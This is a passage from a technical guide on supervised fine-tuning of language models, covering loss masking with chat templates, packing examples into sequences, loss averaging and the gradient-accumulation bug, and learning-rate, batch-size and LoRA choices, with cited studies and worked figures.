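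Software can find the responses in two ways. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) applies the template to everything before the assistant's response, including the header, counts the resulting tokens, and starts the loss after them. TRL uses markers that the template places around the assistant's text. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, for which it supplies a patched template with these markers. The patched template should also be prefix-preserving, meaning that adding a message never changes the text before it. Otherwise, a prefix rendered on its own may not match the start of the full conversation.

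### The evidence on training with prompts

Including prompts in the loss gives the model more text to learn from, but also trains it to write users' questions. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven small datasets, with and without loss on the instructions. They left the template tokens out of the loss. Including the instructions raised the average over 18 standard tasks for every dataset, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. On AlpacaEval, a chat test, one win rate rose from 21.5% to 30.8% and another from 4.4% to 9.8%. With LIMA's data, the win rate didn't change.

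The gains were largest when instructions were long and answers short, or when there were few examples. Shi and colleagues attribute this to reduced overfitting, since the models trained with loss on instructions had higher loss on their training data but lower loss on new data. Their table supports this explanation. The untuned base model averaged 49.3 on the 18 tasks, a higher score than six of the seven models trained with loss on instructions, so the method mostly reduced how much fine-tuning lowered scores on those tasks.

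*Instruction Fine-Tuning: Does Prompt Loss Matter?* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) tested ten prompt weights from 0 to 1 with two Llama models and three versions of the Alpaca data. The weight had a statistically significant effect only in the version with short answers, where answers averaged 15 tokens and prompts averaged 179. The best weight there was about 0.24, at which the prompts carry roughly three quarters of the total weight because they are much longer. Training became less stable at small weights above zero, although stability was the usual argument for using a small weight. The model's parameters stayed closer to those of the base model, which again suggests less overfitting.

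The size of this effect may not carry over to ordinary data. Huerta-Enochian and Ko made the short-answer version by reversing longer examples, so that the model had to work out the prompt from the answer. The original answers became part of the prompts, so counting the prompts in the loss meant training on those answers again. This probably explains much of the roughly 20-point gain on long-answer tests. The gain on multiple-choice and short-answer tests was under two points.

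The largest newer test gives stronger evidence against the usual mask, which puts no weight on prompts and full weight on responses. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models with different weights on prompts and responses, using five base models and three datasets. The usual mask did not have the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Full weight on both prompts and responses was best in only one. The best weights beat the usual mask by 6.55% on average.

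That average overstates what a team should expect. Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 settings for each combination after seeing the benchmark scores, so some of the gain is luck. The median gain was under 3%, and a few large gains, such as 20% for Mistral-7B on the cleaned Alpaca data, raised the average. They also recommend lowering the weight on responses, but this advice is hard to interpret because, when prompts have no weight, it only multiplies the whole loss by a constant. The Adam family of optimizers, which is the usual choice for training, largely cancels such constants. The ratio of the two weights probably matters more than either value.

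Results also conflict on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions. In Chatterjee and colleagues' experiments, the prompt weight that gave the best score was higher for IFEval than for the other four benchmarks, averaging 0.48. Hugging Face, however, found that masking the user's turns when training SmolLM3 helped IFEval more than any other benchmark, perhaps because the model became less likely to restate the prompt. Most scores improved by a few points at most. The test data for SmolLM3 averaged about 2,150 tokens per response and 266 per context, so based on Huerta-Enochian and Ko's results, training on its prompts should help little.

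The illustrative dataset, with 150-token prompts and 350-token responses, also falls on the long-answer side, so training on responses only is the sensible default. If the team is training a classifier or another model that answers in a few words, a prompt weight of 0.1 to 0.25 is worth trying, preferably with several seeds and a benchmark that the team didn't use to choose the weight.

### Reasoning and tool calls

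An agent's conversation also contains text that neither the user nor the model wrote, such as search results and program output. *What Broke & Why* warns that if these tokens count in the loss, the model learns to predict the search engine's output as though it were its own choice. The model may then make up a result after a tool call instead of waiting for the real one. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), on models that edit images with code, trains on the reasoning and tool calls but not on what the tools return. The tools don't run during SFT because their results are already in the data.

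Reasoning text complicates this because many templates save space by deleting it from earlier responses once the user sends a new message, leaving only the answers. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* describes a template that keeps or prunes reasoning depending on context. If a team applies such a template and then trains on every response, the earlier responses will lack reasoning, and the model will learn to answer without thinking first.

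Chang and colleagues avoid this in Rufus-Air by ending an example at each completed response. An assistant message counts as an intermediate step only if it makes a tool call and a tool result follows immediately. Otherwise it completes the response. The whole chain of reasoning, calls and results since the last real user request then stays together, with these rules:

| Part of the session | In the input | In the loss |
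|---|---|---|
| System message and tool descriptions | Yes | No |
| Earlier requests and answers | Yes | No |
| Reasoning behind earlier answers | No | No |
| Latest user request | Yes | No |
| Reasoning and tool calls since that request | Yes | Yes |
| Tool results since that request | Yes | No |
| Final answer | Yes | Yes |

Each earlier answer is a target in its own example, with its reasoning intact. Under these rules, the loss is computed on 61% of the mixture's 44.5 billion tokens.

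For SmolLM3, Hugging Face instead kept the reasoning from all turns in the training text. One sequence can then train every answer with its reasoning, without repeating the earlier dialogue. But if the serving template removes earlier reasoning, the model will have trained with context that is missing in use. Neither team reports a direct comparison. Rufus-Air's method seems safer for a product that deletes earlier reasoning, since its training examples resemble the inputs the model will receive.

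Templates also differ in how they switch reasoning on and off and how they write tool calls. The template in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for an NVIDIA model, starts the response with an empty reasoning block when the model should answer directly and an open one when it should reason first. An earlier version also marked the two modes with written tags, which the developers removed for simplicity. SmolLM3 instead puts the mode in the system message. The empty block needs no loss if the serving software inserts it, because it is then part of the prompt, but it must be included in the loss if the model is to choose the mode itself.

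The NVIDIA template and Olmo 3's unified format both list the available tools in the system message. In the NVIDIA template, the model writes each call between tags, with a separate tag for each parameter. In Olmo 3's format, the model writes calls like Python function calls, and results are returned under a separate role for the environment. The available evidence doesn't favour either syntax. Keeping to one format probably matters more, given the Olmo 3 developers' experience. Giving results their own role makes them easier to mask than storing them as user messages or inside the assistant's turn.

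### Faults that do not stop the run

SmolLM3's developers found one such fault by chance. A bug in their data processing had removed the system message from every training example, and the template had inserted its default message instead. Nearly two thirds of the examples in that mixture came from datasets in which the system message gave the assistant its instructions or persona. The model ignored a request to act like a pirate, but its benchmark scores looked fine, and fixing the bug didn't change them. Reading a few fully formatted examples before training would have exposed the bug.

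A template can also differ between training and serving because of a missing line break, a different default system message or a patched training template. The playbook's printed token list has a stray token between two messages, apparently from indentation in the template file. The usual symptom is a model that scores well in the team's own tests but worse in the product, or one that prints role names in its answers. To find the difference, the team can send one conversation through both systems and compare the token IDs, since different strings can look the same on screen. The team should then version the template and the weights together.

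Doubled start tokens have a similar cause. Input to many models should begin with a single special token. If the template writes it and the tokeniser adds another, every training example begins with two. The model may adapt to two and then receive only one in use, or the reverse. At most, quality drops slightly for no obvious reason, so the team should count the start tokens instead of relying on the output. The team can fix this by turning off the tokeniser's automatic special tokens when it encodes text that has already been through the template.

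The most noticeable fault is a model that gives a good answer but doesn't stop, often continuing with an invented question from the user. This can happen when padding is masked incorrectly. To make examples equally long, software fills the short ones with a padding token and leaves the padding out of the loss. If the tokeniser has no padding token, TRL uses the end-of-sequence token. If the template also ends turns with that token, code that masks every occurrence of it, instead of only the positions after the example ends, will mask the real end-of-turn tokens too, so the model isn't trained to produce them.

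The average loss can't reveal this fault. With 350-token responses, the end-of-turn token is one of every 350 that should count. Even if the model gave it a probability of only 2%, the average loss would rise by 0.011. A better test is to measure the loss on end-of-turn tokens separately and count how many sample answers reach the length limit. Answers can also run to the limit if the model learned one stop token and the serving software checks for another. Hugging Face gives the example of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the user has to set the end token to match the chat template.

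Truncation can remove the end of a response, including its end-of-turn token. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each example. In the version of the illustrative dataset with 950-token mathematics solutions, an average problem has 1,110 tokens, including a 150-token prompt and ten template tokens. TRL would cut the last 86, which probably include the final answer. A model trained this way may do well on short questions but fail to finish long ones. Comparing each example's length with the limit before training is enough to catch the problem.

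Encoding text in pieces can produce different tokens from encoding it whole. Most tokenisers join a space to the word after it. If a prompt ends with a space and the answer is "Dodoma", the space is a separate token when the prompt is encoded alone, but becomes part of " Dodoma" when the whole text is encoded. A loss mask based on the prompt's length in tokens then starts one token late and leaves out the first word of the answer. The symptom is an answer that begins oddly and then recovers. Chat templates reduce the risk because special tokens don't merge with their neighbours, but the line break after the role name can still merge with one at the start of the response.

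Encoding can also fail when a message quotes a special token, as a demonstration about chat templates might. The tokeniser may encode the quoted text as the real marker and end the turn early. Disabling special tokens when encoding the message text prevents this. For data the model generated itself, the team can store the token IDs as well as the text. Chang and colleagues do something similar in Rufus-Air's reinforcement learning, passing tokens directly between generation and training.

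### Assertions to run before training

*What Broke & Why* recommends building the mask segment by segment along with the tokens, then checking that both have the same length, that the mask contains only zeros and ones, and that at least one token counts. A mask that counts every token would pass all three checks, so the team needs stricter ones too. For each example, before packing, the program should stop if any of these conditions fails:

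- The token list and the mask have the same length, and every mask value is one that the team chose.
- At least one token counts, and the example is within the length limit.
- Decoding the counted tokens gives exactly the assistant text that the team meant to train on, plus its end-of-turn tokens.
- The number of counted end-of-turn tokens equals the number of assistant messages in the loss.
- The sequence has one start-of-text token if the model uses one, and none otherwise.
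- The tokens before each trained response match those that the serving software produces for the same conversation.
- No special token comes from the text of a message.

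## Packing examples into sequences and weighting the loss

Graphics processors (GPUs) work on rectangular blocks of numbers, so all rows in a batch must be the same length, but training examples range from a few tokens to many thousands. Padding the short ones wastes computation, so training software can pack several examples into each row instead.

### Padding, grouping and packing

Suppose the window, the longest sequence the team trains on, is 4,096 tokens, and seven examples have 3,000, 2,500, 1,500, 1,000, 800, 700 and 300 tokens. Padding each example to the full window takes 28,672 positions, of which only 9,800 (34%) hold real tokens.

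First-fit-decreasing sorts the examples from longest to shortest and puts each one in the first sequence with enough room. NVIDIA's *Sequence Packing and Dynamic Batching* describes it as a good general-purpose algorithm. The 3,000-token example opens the first sequence and the 2,500-token example opens the second. The 1,500-token example doesn't fit in the 1,096 positions left in the first sequence, so it goes in the second. The 1,000-token example fits in the first, and the last three share a third sequence. The first two sequences are each 98% full, and the three together are 80% full. The overall figure would be higher in a large dataset, because only the last few sequences stay half empty.

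Padding to the full window is a weak baseline, however. As Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* explains, software usually pads only to the longest example in the batch. It can also sort the examples and batch those of similar length:

| Method | Positions processed | Share holding real tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pad each example to 4,096 | 28,672 | 34% |
| One batch, padded to its longest example | 21,000 | 47% |
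| Three batches grouped by length, each padded to its longest example | 11,400 | 86% |
| Three packed sequences | 12,288 | 80% |

Grouping by length works better in this small case, and it also removes nearly all padding in a large dataset. But the batches differ from one another. One gradient step might use only short chat answers and the next only long mathematics solutions, and the batches of short examples may leave much of the GPU idle. Packed sequences are all about the same size, and each can contain both short and long examples.

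Another option is padding-free batching, in which the software draws a random batch and then joins its examples end to end in one row. The number of examples per step stays fixed, but the number of tokens varies.

### Keeping examples apart

Attention is how a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes each token. In the first packed sequence above, the 1,000-token example follows 3,000 tokens of unrelated text. Unless attention stops at the boundary between examples, the model learns to answer one user while attending to another user's conversation, which never happens in use.

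The software therefore lets each token attend only to earlier tokens of its own example and restarts the position numbers at zero where each example begins. Many current models encode only the distance between two tokens, so a shift in the position numbers changes little once attention between examples is blocked. Restarting them still matters because some software uses the restarts to find the boundaries between examples.

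A full table of permitted connections would take a lot of memory for a long sequence. Variable-length attention kernels, which are low-level GPU programs, need only the running totals of the example lengths, as IBM Research's *Improving Hugging Face training efficiency through packing with flash attention* describes. For the first sequence, these totals are 0, 3,000 and 4,000, and the kernel treats each example as a separate sequence. This also reduces computation, since the two examples have about 5 million connections when kept apart and 8 million when joined.

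According to Hugging Face's *Padding-free training*, kernels that receive no information about the boundaries between examples treat the whole row as one sequence and raise no error. Some newer models, including Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, replace part of their attention with layers that ignore position numbers, so restarting the numbers has no effect on those layers. They need the boundaries passed explicitly and the right kernels installed, because the fallback code mixes the examples even when it receives the boundaries.

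A team can test for this by comparing an example's loss when packed with its loss alone, which must match within rounding. The test should use the second or a later example in the sequence, because the first has nothing before it and passes even when the boundaries are missing. It is best to turn off dropout (the random disabling of parts of the network during training), use 32-bit arithmetic and compare the losses token by token. A second check is to replace the first example with different text of the same length, which shouldn't change the second example's loss.

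The same test works for padding, which can also leak into the computation. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) added incompletely masked padding to the inputs of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Even small amounts changed the models' internal activity, lowered the quality of smaller models' output and weakened safety behaviour. The study covered models in use, so the effect may differ in size during training.

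### Evidence on boundaries and speed

Packing with boundaries goes back to *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (Krell et al., 2021), which used it to pretrain BERT, an early language model. With the same average number of examples per weight update, the packed and unpacked runs had comparable scores on a question-answering test. The speed-up was only slightly smaller than expected from the reduction in padding.

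For instruction tuning, Meta's *OPT-IML* (2022) provides the most direct comparison. It reports that blocking attention between examples packed into 2,048-token sequences improved both stability and performance. For pretraining, *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding et al., 2024) reports that blocking attention between packed documents raised reading comprehension from 46.7% to 47.9% and context following from 40.6% to 42.4%, but slightly lowered a summarisation score. These gains are small, but blocking attention also reduces computation, so there is little reason not to do it.

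*Threshold Filtering Packing for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) instead packs related examples together, so that the earlier text is useful context. The result then depends on which examples share a sequence, a complication that boundaries avoid.

The largest comparison of packing with padding in SFT is by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Packing Analysis*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights on four datasets of 69,000 to 1.2 million conversations. Packing whole conversations made training 3.7 to 6.7 times faster for the same number of epochs and raised the average score on six benchmarks by 0.8 to 4.4 points.

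Both figures need qualification. The padded baseline was probably inefficient, because a padded step took nearly as long as a packed step with several times as many conversations. The researchers also used the same number of rows per batch and the same learning rate for both methods. On the smallest dataset, the packed 8-billion-weight model therefore took 492 large steps and the padded one took 1,964 small steps, which could explain the gain in quality. It is safer to conclude that packing did no general harm than that it improved quality.

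In one experiment, however, Wang and colleagues trained on 200,000 single-turn conversations, and packing substantially lowered the score on a mathematics test whose prompts include worked examples. They relied on an end-of-sequence token to separate the conversations, and suggest that the model learned to ignore earlier context because it was never relevant. The score recovered when 2.5% to 5% of the data was multi-turn conversations, and packing did not lower the score with a second single-turn dataset. Blocking attention between conversations should prevent the problem, because the model then never sees the irrelevant context. A team whose data is entirely single-turn, like the 60,000 illustrative pairs, has the most reason to check the boundaries between its packed examples.

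Recently reported speedups are more modest. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) describes a coding system trained on 2,048-token packed sequences with boundaries. Padding stayed below 4% of positions, and throughput was more than double that of ordinary padding. IBM Research reports speedups of up to two times, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two to four times as a rule of thumb for data with widely varying lengths. Packing saves little when examples have similar lengths.

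### Examples that are too long

The fastest packing method joins all the examples into one stream and cuts it every 4,096 tokens. This leaves no padding but splits examples at arbitrary points. The second half of a split example is an answer without its question, or a series of tool calls without the tool descriptions.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) compares several methods in mid-training, using 73 billion tokens for most runs. Joining and cutting split 30.2% of the documents. The developers then had each model write patches for software bugs and measured how similar these were to the correct patches, and how many were empty:

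| Method | Padding | Similarity to correct patch | Empty patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join and cut | 0% | 16.7% | 38.9% |
| Pad instead of splitting | 17.6% | 16.9% | 34.4% |
| Best-fit packing | 0.01% | 17.8% | 36.3% |
| Best-fit, over-long documents split into chunks | 0.01% | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Best-fit, over-long documents dropped | 0.01% | 20.8% | 24.3% |

Best-fit packing puts each document in the sequence where it leaves the least unused space. This helped a little, but a rule for handling documents longer than the context window helped much more. Dropping those documents gave the best scores, although the developers split them instead in their main training. The scores are a rough measure because they are based on similarity to the correct patch, and a different patch can also fix the bug.

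Wang and colleagues got similar results for SFT. In all eight combinations of model and dataset, packing whole conversations gave a higher IFEval score than joining and cutting them, by 0.9 to 5.8 points. On the smallest dataset, packing whole conversations took about a third fewer steps. Joining and cutting leaves no padding, so whole-conversation packing must have discarded nearly a third of the tokens. The smaller model still scored 5.6 points higher on IFEval when trained on whole conversations.

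TRL's default packing method, best-fit, cuts off the end of any example longer than the window, as TRL also does without packing. *CodeForge-MA* cuts from the beginning instead, which keeps the answer but may lose the system message or the question. For most SFT data, it is safer to drop examples that don't fit, or to lengthen the window if there are many of them.

### Sequence length and examples per step

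Long agent sessions have led developers to use windows far longer than 4,096 tokens. Chang and colleagues used 128,000 tokens for Rufus-Air, and Yang and colleagues packed all the SFT data for Nemotron-Cascade 2 into sequences of up to 256,000. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes another NVIDIA model, whose second SFT stage uses a window of 512,000 tokens and 32 sequences per step.

A team with short examples doesn't need such lengths. NVIDIA's *Packed Sequences* suggests starting at 8,192, which holds about 16 of the illustrative 500-token pairs. The team then has to reduce its batch size, because a batch of 128 packed sequences would hold about 2,100 pairs and cut an epoch from 469 steps to 29. Eight packed sequences per step hold about 131 pairs, close to the original 128. For a fair comparison of window lengths, NVIDIA recommends keeping the number of token positions per step constant,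 as with 32 sequences of 2,048, 16 of 4,096 or 8 of 8,192, which all give 65,536. A new window length also changes which examples get cut, so the team should repeat its checks.

Published batch sizes are ambiguous for the same reason. Chang and colleagues report a batch size of 4,096 sequences. These must be individual examples, because 4,096 full packed sequences per step would use up the 44.5 billion tokens in about 85 steps, but the first epoch took 2,370.

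### Token average or example average

Once a batch contains several examples, the software has to combine their losses into one number. Let $S_i$ be the summed loss of example $i$, $n_i$ its number of supervised tokens and $B$ the number of examples. The two usual choices are

$$L_{\text{token}}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i n_i}\qquad\qquad L_{\text{example}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_i\frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

Take a 10-token answer with a mean loss of 2.0 and a 990-token answer with a mean loss of 1.0:

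| | Token average | Example average |
|---|---|---|
| Combined loss | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| Short answer's share of the weight | 1% | 50% |
| Weight of each token in the short answer | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Weight of each token in the long answer | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The token average gives more weight to long reasoning and code. The example average shifts weight towards short answers, such as brief refusals and one-word classifications, and each of their tokens gets 99 times the weight of a token in the long answer. This can make training noisier, because a few tokens have a large influence on each step. The example average also changes the mixture. In the illustrative dataset of chat and mathematics, the weight of mathematics falls from 54% to 20%.

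Developers use both the token average and the example average. Chang and colleagues used the token average. *Nemotron 3 Super* starts with the token average and switches to an average over conversations in the second stage, to stop long outputs from dominating. *Megrez2 Technical Report* (2025) describes averaging within each turn of a conversation and reports significantly better accuracy, especially in complex multi-turn conversations. The token average is a sensible default for a team that has already set its mixture by supervised tokens. If the finished model handles long answers well but gets short ones wrong, the example average is worth trying. With packing, the example average requires the software to track which tokens belong to which example.

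Batching can also change the loss weights unintentionally. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), on models that process speech, points out that when the software averages the loss over the tokens in each batch, a token in a batch with few supervised tokens gets more weight. If batches of eight are grouped by length, a batch of 50-token answers has 400 supervised tokens and a batch of 950-token answers has 7,600, so a token in the first gets 19 times the weight of one in the second. Over an epoch, averaging over tokens then behaves much like averaging over examples. Adam-family optimizers rescale their updates, so the effect on the model doesn't follow these ratios exactly. Packing reduces the problem because packed batches contain similar numbers of tokens.

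### The gradient-accumulation fault

A GPU often can't hold a whole batch in memory. With gradient accumulation, the software processes the batch in smaller parts, adds up their gradients and only then updates the weights. The result should be the same as if it had processed the whole batch at once.

Until October 2024, several common training libraries calculated the token average within each part and then averaged the parts, instead of averaging over all the tokens at once. If the 10-token and 990-token answers fall in different parts, this gives (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5 instead of 1.01. With one example per part, the software computed the example average while its users thought they had the token average. With several examples per part, the result was between the two averages and depended on how much memory the GPU had.

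Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, traced the fault for Unsloth, their fine-tuning library. Someone had noticed the mismatch in 2021, and a popular explanation was rounding error. When they kept the total batch size the same but divided it into more parts, the loss was higher. All the loss curves matched once they removed the division by the token count, which showed that this division was the cause. Hugging Face followed a day later with a correction for its own widely used library, in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024).

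The fault was hard to see because training ran normally and the loss still fell. It can also make the reported loss too low as well as too high. If the 10-token answer had a mean loss of 0.5, the faulty average would be 0.75 and the correct one 0.995. Daniel and Michael also showed that the trained weights moved further from those of a whole-batch run as the number of parts grew, but we can't tell from that distance whether the models were worse. Since some developers choose the example average on purpose, older models trained with the fault were not necessarily bad. Their results are harder to reproduce on different hardware, though, and comparisons of batch settings from that time may partly reflect the fault.

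Training on several GPUs can cause the same error, because each one knows only its own token count. The correct token average divides the summed loss by the number of supervised tokens across all devices and all parts of the batch:

$$L=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{a=1}^{A} S_{k,a}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{a=1}^{A} n_{k,a}}$$

Here $S_{k,a}$ and $n_{k,a}$ are the summed loss and the token count of part $a$ on device $k$. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024), by a developer of Hugging Face's library, shows how to implement this. The devices first add up their token counts to get the total $N$. Each device then divides its summed loss by $N$ and multiplies by the number of devices $K$, because the software later averages the gradients over the devices. With the two answers on two devices, the losses are 2 × 20/1,000 = 0.04 and 2 × 990/1,000 =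 1.98, and their average is the correct value, 1.01.

muellerzr found that skipping the exchange of counts between devices gave very similar results and saved some communication. That test used ordinary encyclopedia text, in which every real token counts. In SFT data, the loss mask makes the counts more uneven, so the exchange is probably worth its small cost. For the example average, the devices share the number of examples instead.

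A custom loss function can reintroduce the fault. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* explains that the function must accept the total token count and divide by it, or the library will go back to dividing by the number of parts. A team can check its setup by running one fixed batch whole, then in eight parts, then across two devices. The loss and gradients should match across all three runs, within rounding error.

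## Choosing the learning rate, batch size and adapter

How far a given learning rate moves each weight depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Most SFT runs use AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight: $m$, the average gradient, and $v$, the average squared gradient. Leaving out a correction that matters only early in the run, one step changes a weight $\theta$ to

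$$\theta-\eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}+\lambda\theta\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. If a weight's gradient stays the same from batch to batch, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is 1 or −1, and the weight moves by about $\eta$ whether the gradient is large or small. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $m$ stays near zero and the weight hardly moves.

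Training on the 60,000 illustrative pairs for two epochs, with 64 pairs per step, would take 60,000 × 2 / 64 = 1,875 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00003, each step changes a weight of 0.02 by about 0.15%, but 1,875 steps in the same direction would move it by 0.056, almost three times its original size.

A learning rate that is too high makes the weights overshoot the minimum. A single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}cw^2$, where $c$ is the curvature, shows why. A plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ turns $w$ into $(1-\eta c)w$. If $\eta c$ is 0.5, the weight halves at every step. If it is 1.5, the weight changes sign at every step but still shrinks. If it is 2.5, the weight's magnitude grows by half at every step and the loss grows without bound. AdamW's update is more complicated, but it also becomes unstable above some learning rate, which differs between models.

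A step can also be too small to change the weights. Many systems store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00003 and rounding gives back the old value. Software usually avoids this by adding up the changes in a 32-bit master copy of the weights. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) shows that training without the master copy also changes how the best learning rate depends on the number of layers being trained.

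### Warm-up, decay and batch size

Warm-up raises the learning rate from near zero to its peak over the first few per cent of the run (here 5%, or 94 steps). This keeps early updates small while AdamW's averages cover too few batches to be reliable and the base model's gradients are often large as it learns the chat format.

Decay lowers the rate again. Each batch is only a sample of the data, so its gradient points partly in the wrong direction. At a constant rate, the weights keep jittering around a good solution, and smaller steps let them settle. The usual cosine schedule falls from the peak to zero, or to a small final value, along half a cosine wave. If it ends at zero, the rate is 85% of the peak after a quarter of the decay, 50% halfway through and 15% after three quarters. Some developers hold the rate constant first. *K2-Horizon* trained its largest model on 280 billion tokens at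 a constant rate, then on 50 billion more while the rate fell to a tenth. The exact shape may not matter much, since *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (Pareja et al.) found that certain simplifications of warm-up and schedule did not hurt small models.

A larger batch gives a more reliable gradient but fewer steps. Averaging over 64 examples instead of 16 halves the random error in the gradient but leaves a quarter as many updates, so the best learning rate can depend on the batch size. In *Neurograf v1* (2026), on a family of Romanian models, the highest rate tested gave the lowest SFT loss. But all those runs used batches of 256, which did worst of the seven sizes compared in a separate test. The developers warn that larger steps partly make up for having few of them, so a high rate may not be best in a longer run with smaller batches.

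### What LoRA trains

LoRA's correction to each frozen weight matrix $W$ is a product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 64, $B$ is 4,096 by 64 and $A$ is 64 by 4,096. Together they have 524,288 weights, 3.1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Training normally starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapter does not change the model at first.

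An adapter mainly saves memory. With AdamW, full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for the master copy and eight for the two averages. That is 128 gigabytes for the 8-billion-weight model, not counting the intermediate results of the calculation. A rank-64 adapter for a model of this size has roughly 175 million weights and needs about 3 gigabytes, plus 16 for the frozen model.

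LoRA also takes less arithmetic, because the software never computes gradients for $W$. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the total at slightly more than two thirds of that for full fine-tuning. For the matrix above, it is 70%. This doesn't always save time. In the Baseten study described below, on a set-up that used only a small part of the GPUs' capacity, the two methods took almost the same time per step.

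The adapter should cover all the layers. In Thinking Machines' tests, an adapter on the attention layers alone did worse than one on the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a model's weights, even when both had about 250 million trainable weights.

Researchers have proposed many refinements of LoRA, but most of the reported gains may come from poorly tuned comparisons. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. They then tested nine variants against plain LoRA over a wide range of rates. With each method at its own best rate, all of them performed within 1% to 2% of one another. Some variants needed a tenth of plain LoRA's rate, and three of these started from a point where the loss had much higher curvature, as expected from the overshooting argument. Plain LoRA with a tuned rate is therefore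 a sensible choice.

### The Baseten study

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, varied these settings one at a time at Baseten, a company that trains and hosts models for customers. They used nine dense models, which apply all their weights to every token: six from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and three from the Llama family, with 1 to 8 billion. Each run trained on 5,000 examples from one of four customer datasets for one epoch, with a cosine schedule. The plan had 1,008 runs:

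| | LoRA (rank 64, α = 32) | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates | 0.00003 to 0.003 | 0.000003 to 0.0001 |
| Batch sizes | 8, 16, 32, 64 | 16, 64 |
| Planned runs | 720 | 288 |

In 970 of the 1,008 runs, validation loss ended lower than it was before fine-tuning. The other 38 were all LoRA runs at the highest learning rate, 0.003, and 16 of them used the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

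The best LoRA rate was about 0.001 at every model size, and using it everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning the rate for each case. The best rate for full fine-tuning was about 0.00003, or 33 times lower. Batch size hardly changed the best rate. Smaller batches reached a lower loss because they allowed more steps, and an epoch took about the same time at every batch size from 8 to 64. The best rate depended more on the dataset. For datasets with long responses, it was about twice as high for full fine-tuning, but only 1.3 to 1.4 times as high for LoRA.

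Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of its reduction in loss. At the default learning rates, the average gap shrank from 0.008 nats in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest, where LoRA gives the correct tokens about 0.3% less probability on average. In a separate set of runs, LoRA scored as well as full fine-tuning or better on the customers' own evaluations. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices that full fine-tuning does not, so two models with similar losses can still differ in other ways.

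Raising the rank helped up to about 64. Compared with rank 64, rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 nats worse, rank 32 was at most 0.003 worse, and rank 128 was less than 0.001 better in three of four cases. An $\alpha$ of 32 was best in all four cases. O'Neill and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed in these tests, so another rank might do slightly better at its own best learning rate.

The schedule test used an 8-billion-weight model with LoRA, two datasets and three batch sizes:

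| Peak rate | Cosine compared with constant |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Constant better in all six cases, by 0.018 nats on average |
| 0.0003 | Almost equal |
| 0.001 | Cosine better in all six cases, by 0.045 nats on average |
| 0.003 | Constant runs ended 1.7 to 5.0 nats above their best checkpoint |

This pattern makes sense because a constant schedule has about twice the average learning rate of a cosine schedule with the same peak. The weights therefore move further, which helps when the peak is too low and hurts when it is already high enough.

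O'Neill and colleagues also compared AdamW with Muon, an optimiser popular for pretraining. AdamW scales each weight's step separately, while Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole and makes the step equally strong in all its main directions. In full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-weight Qwen model, Muon lowered the loss by at most 0.012 nats compared with AdamW, using about a third of AdamW's learning rate. Task scores were level, but Muon's IFEval score was higher on all four datasets, by 9 points on average. This is promising for teams that want to keep general instruction-following, though it comes from one selected checkpoint per method and dataset. Muon's loss also rose much faster when the learning rate was too high, so AdamW is the safer default.

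### Limits of the Baseten results

Baseten sells training services, and the datasets belong to its customers, so outsiders can't repeat the exact experiments. The data is also unusual because a model drafted each answer and revised it until it passed an evaluation built with the customer. The fine-tuned models were later scored with the same evaluation, so good scores show that a model fits the task as specified, not that an independent judge would prefer it. The training answers also contradict each other less than those in ordinary data would, and the best learning rate could differ on noisier data. The prompts averaged 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, compared with 150 in the illustrative dataset.

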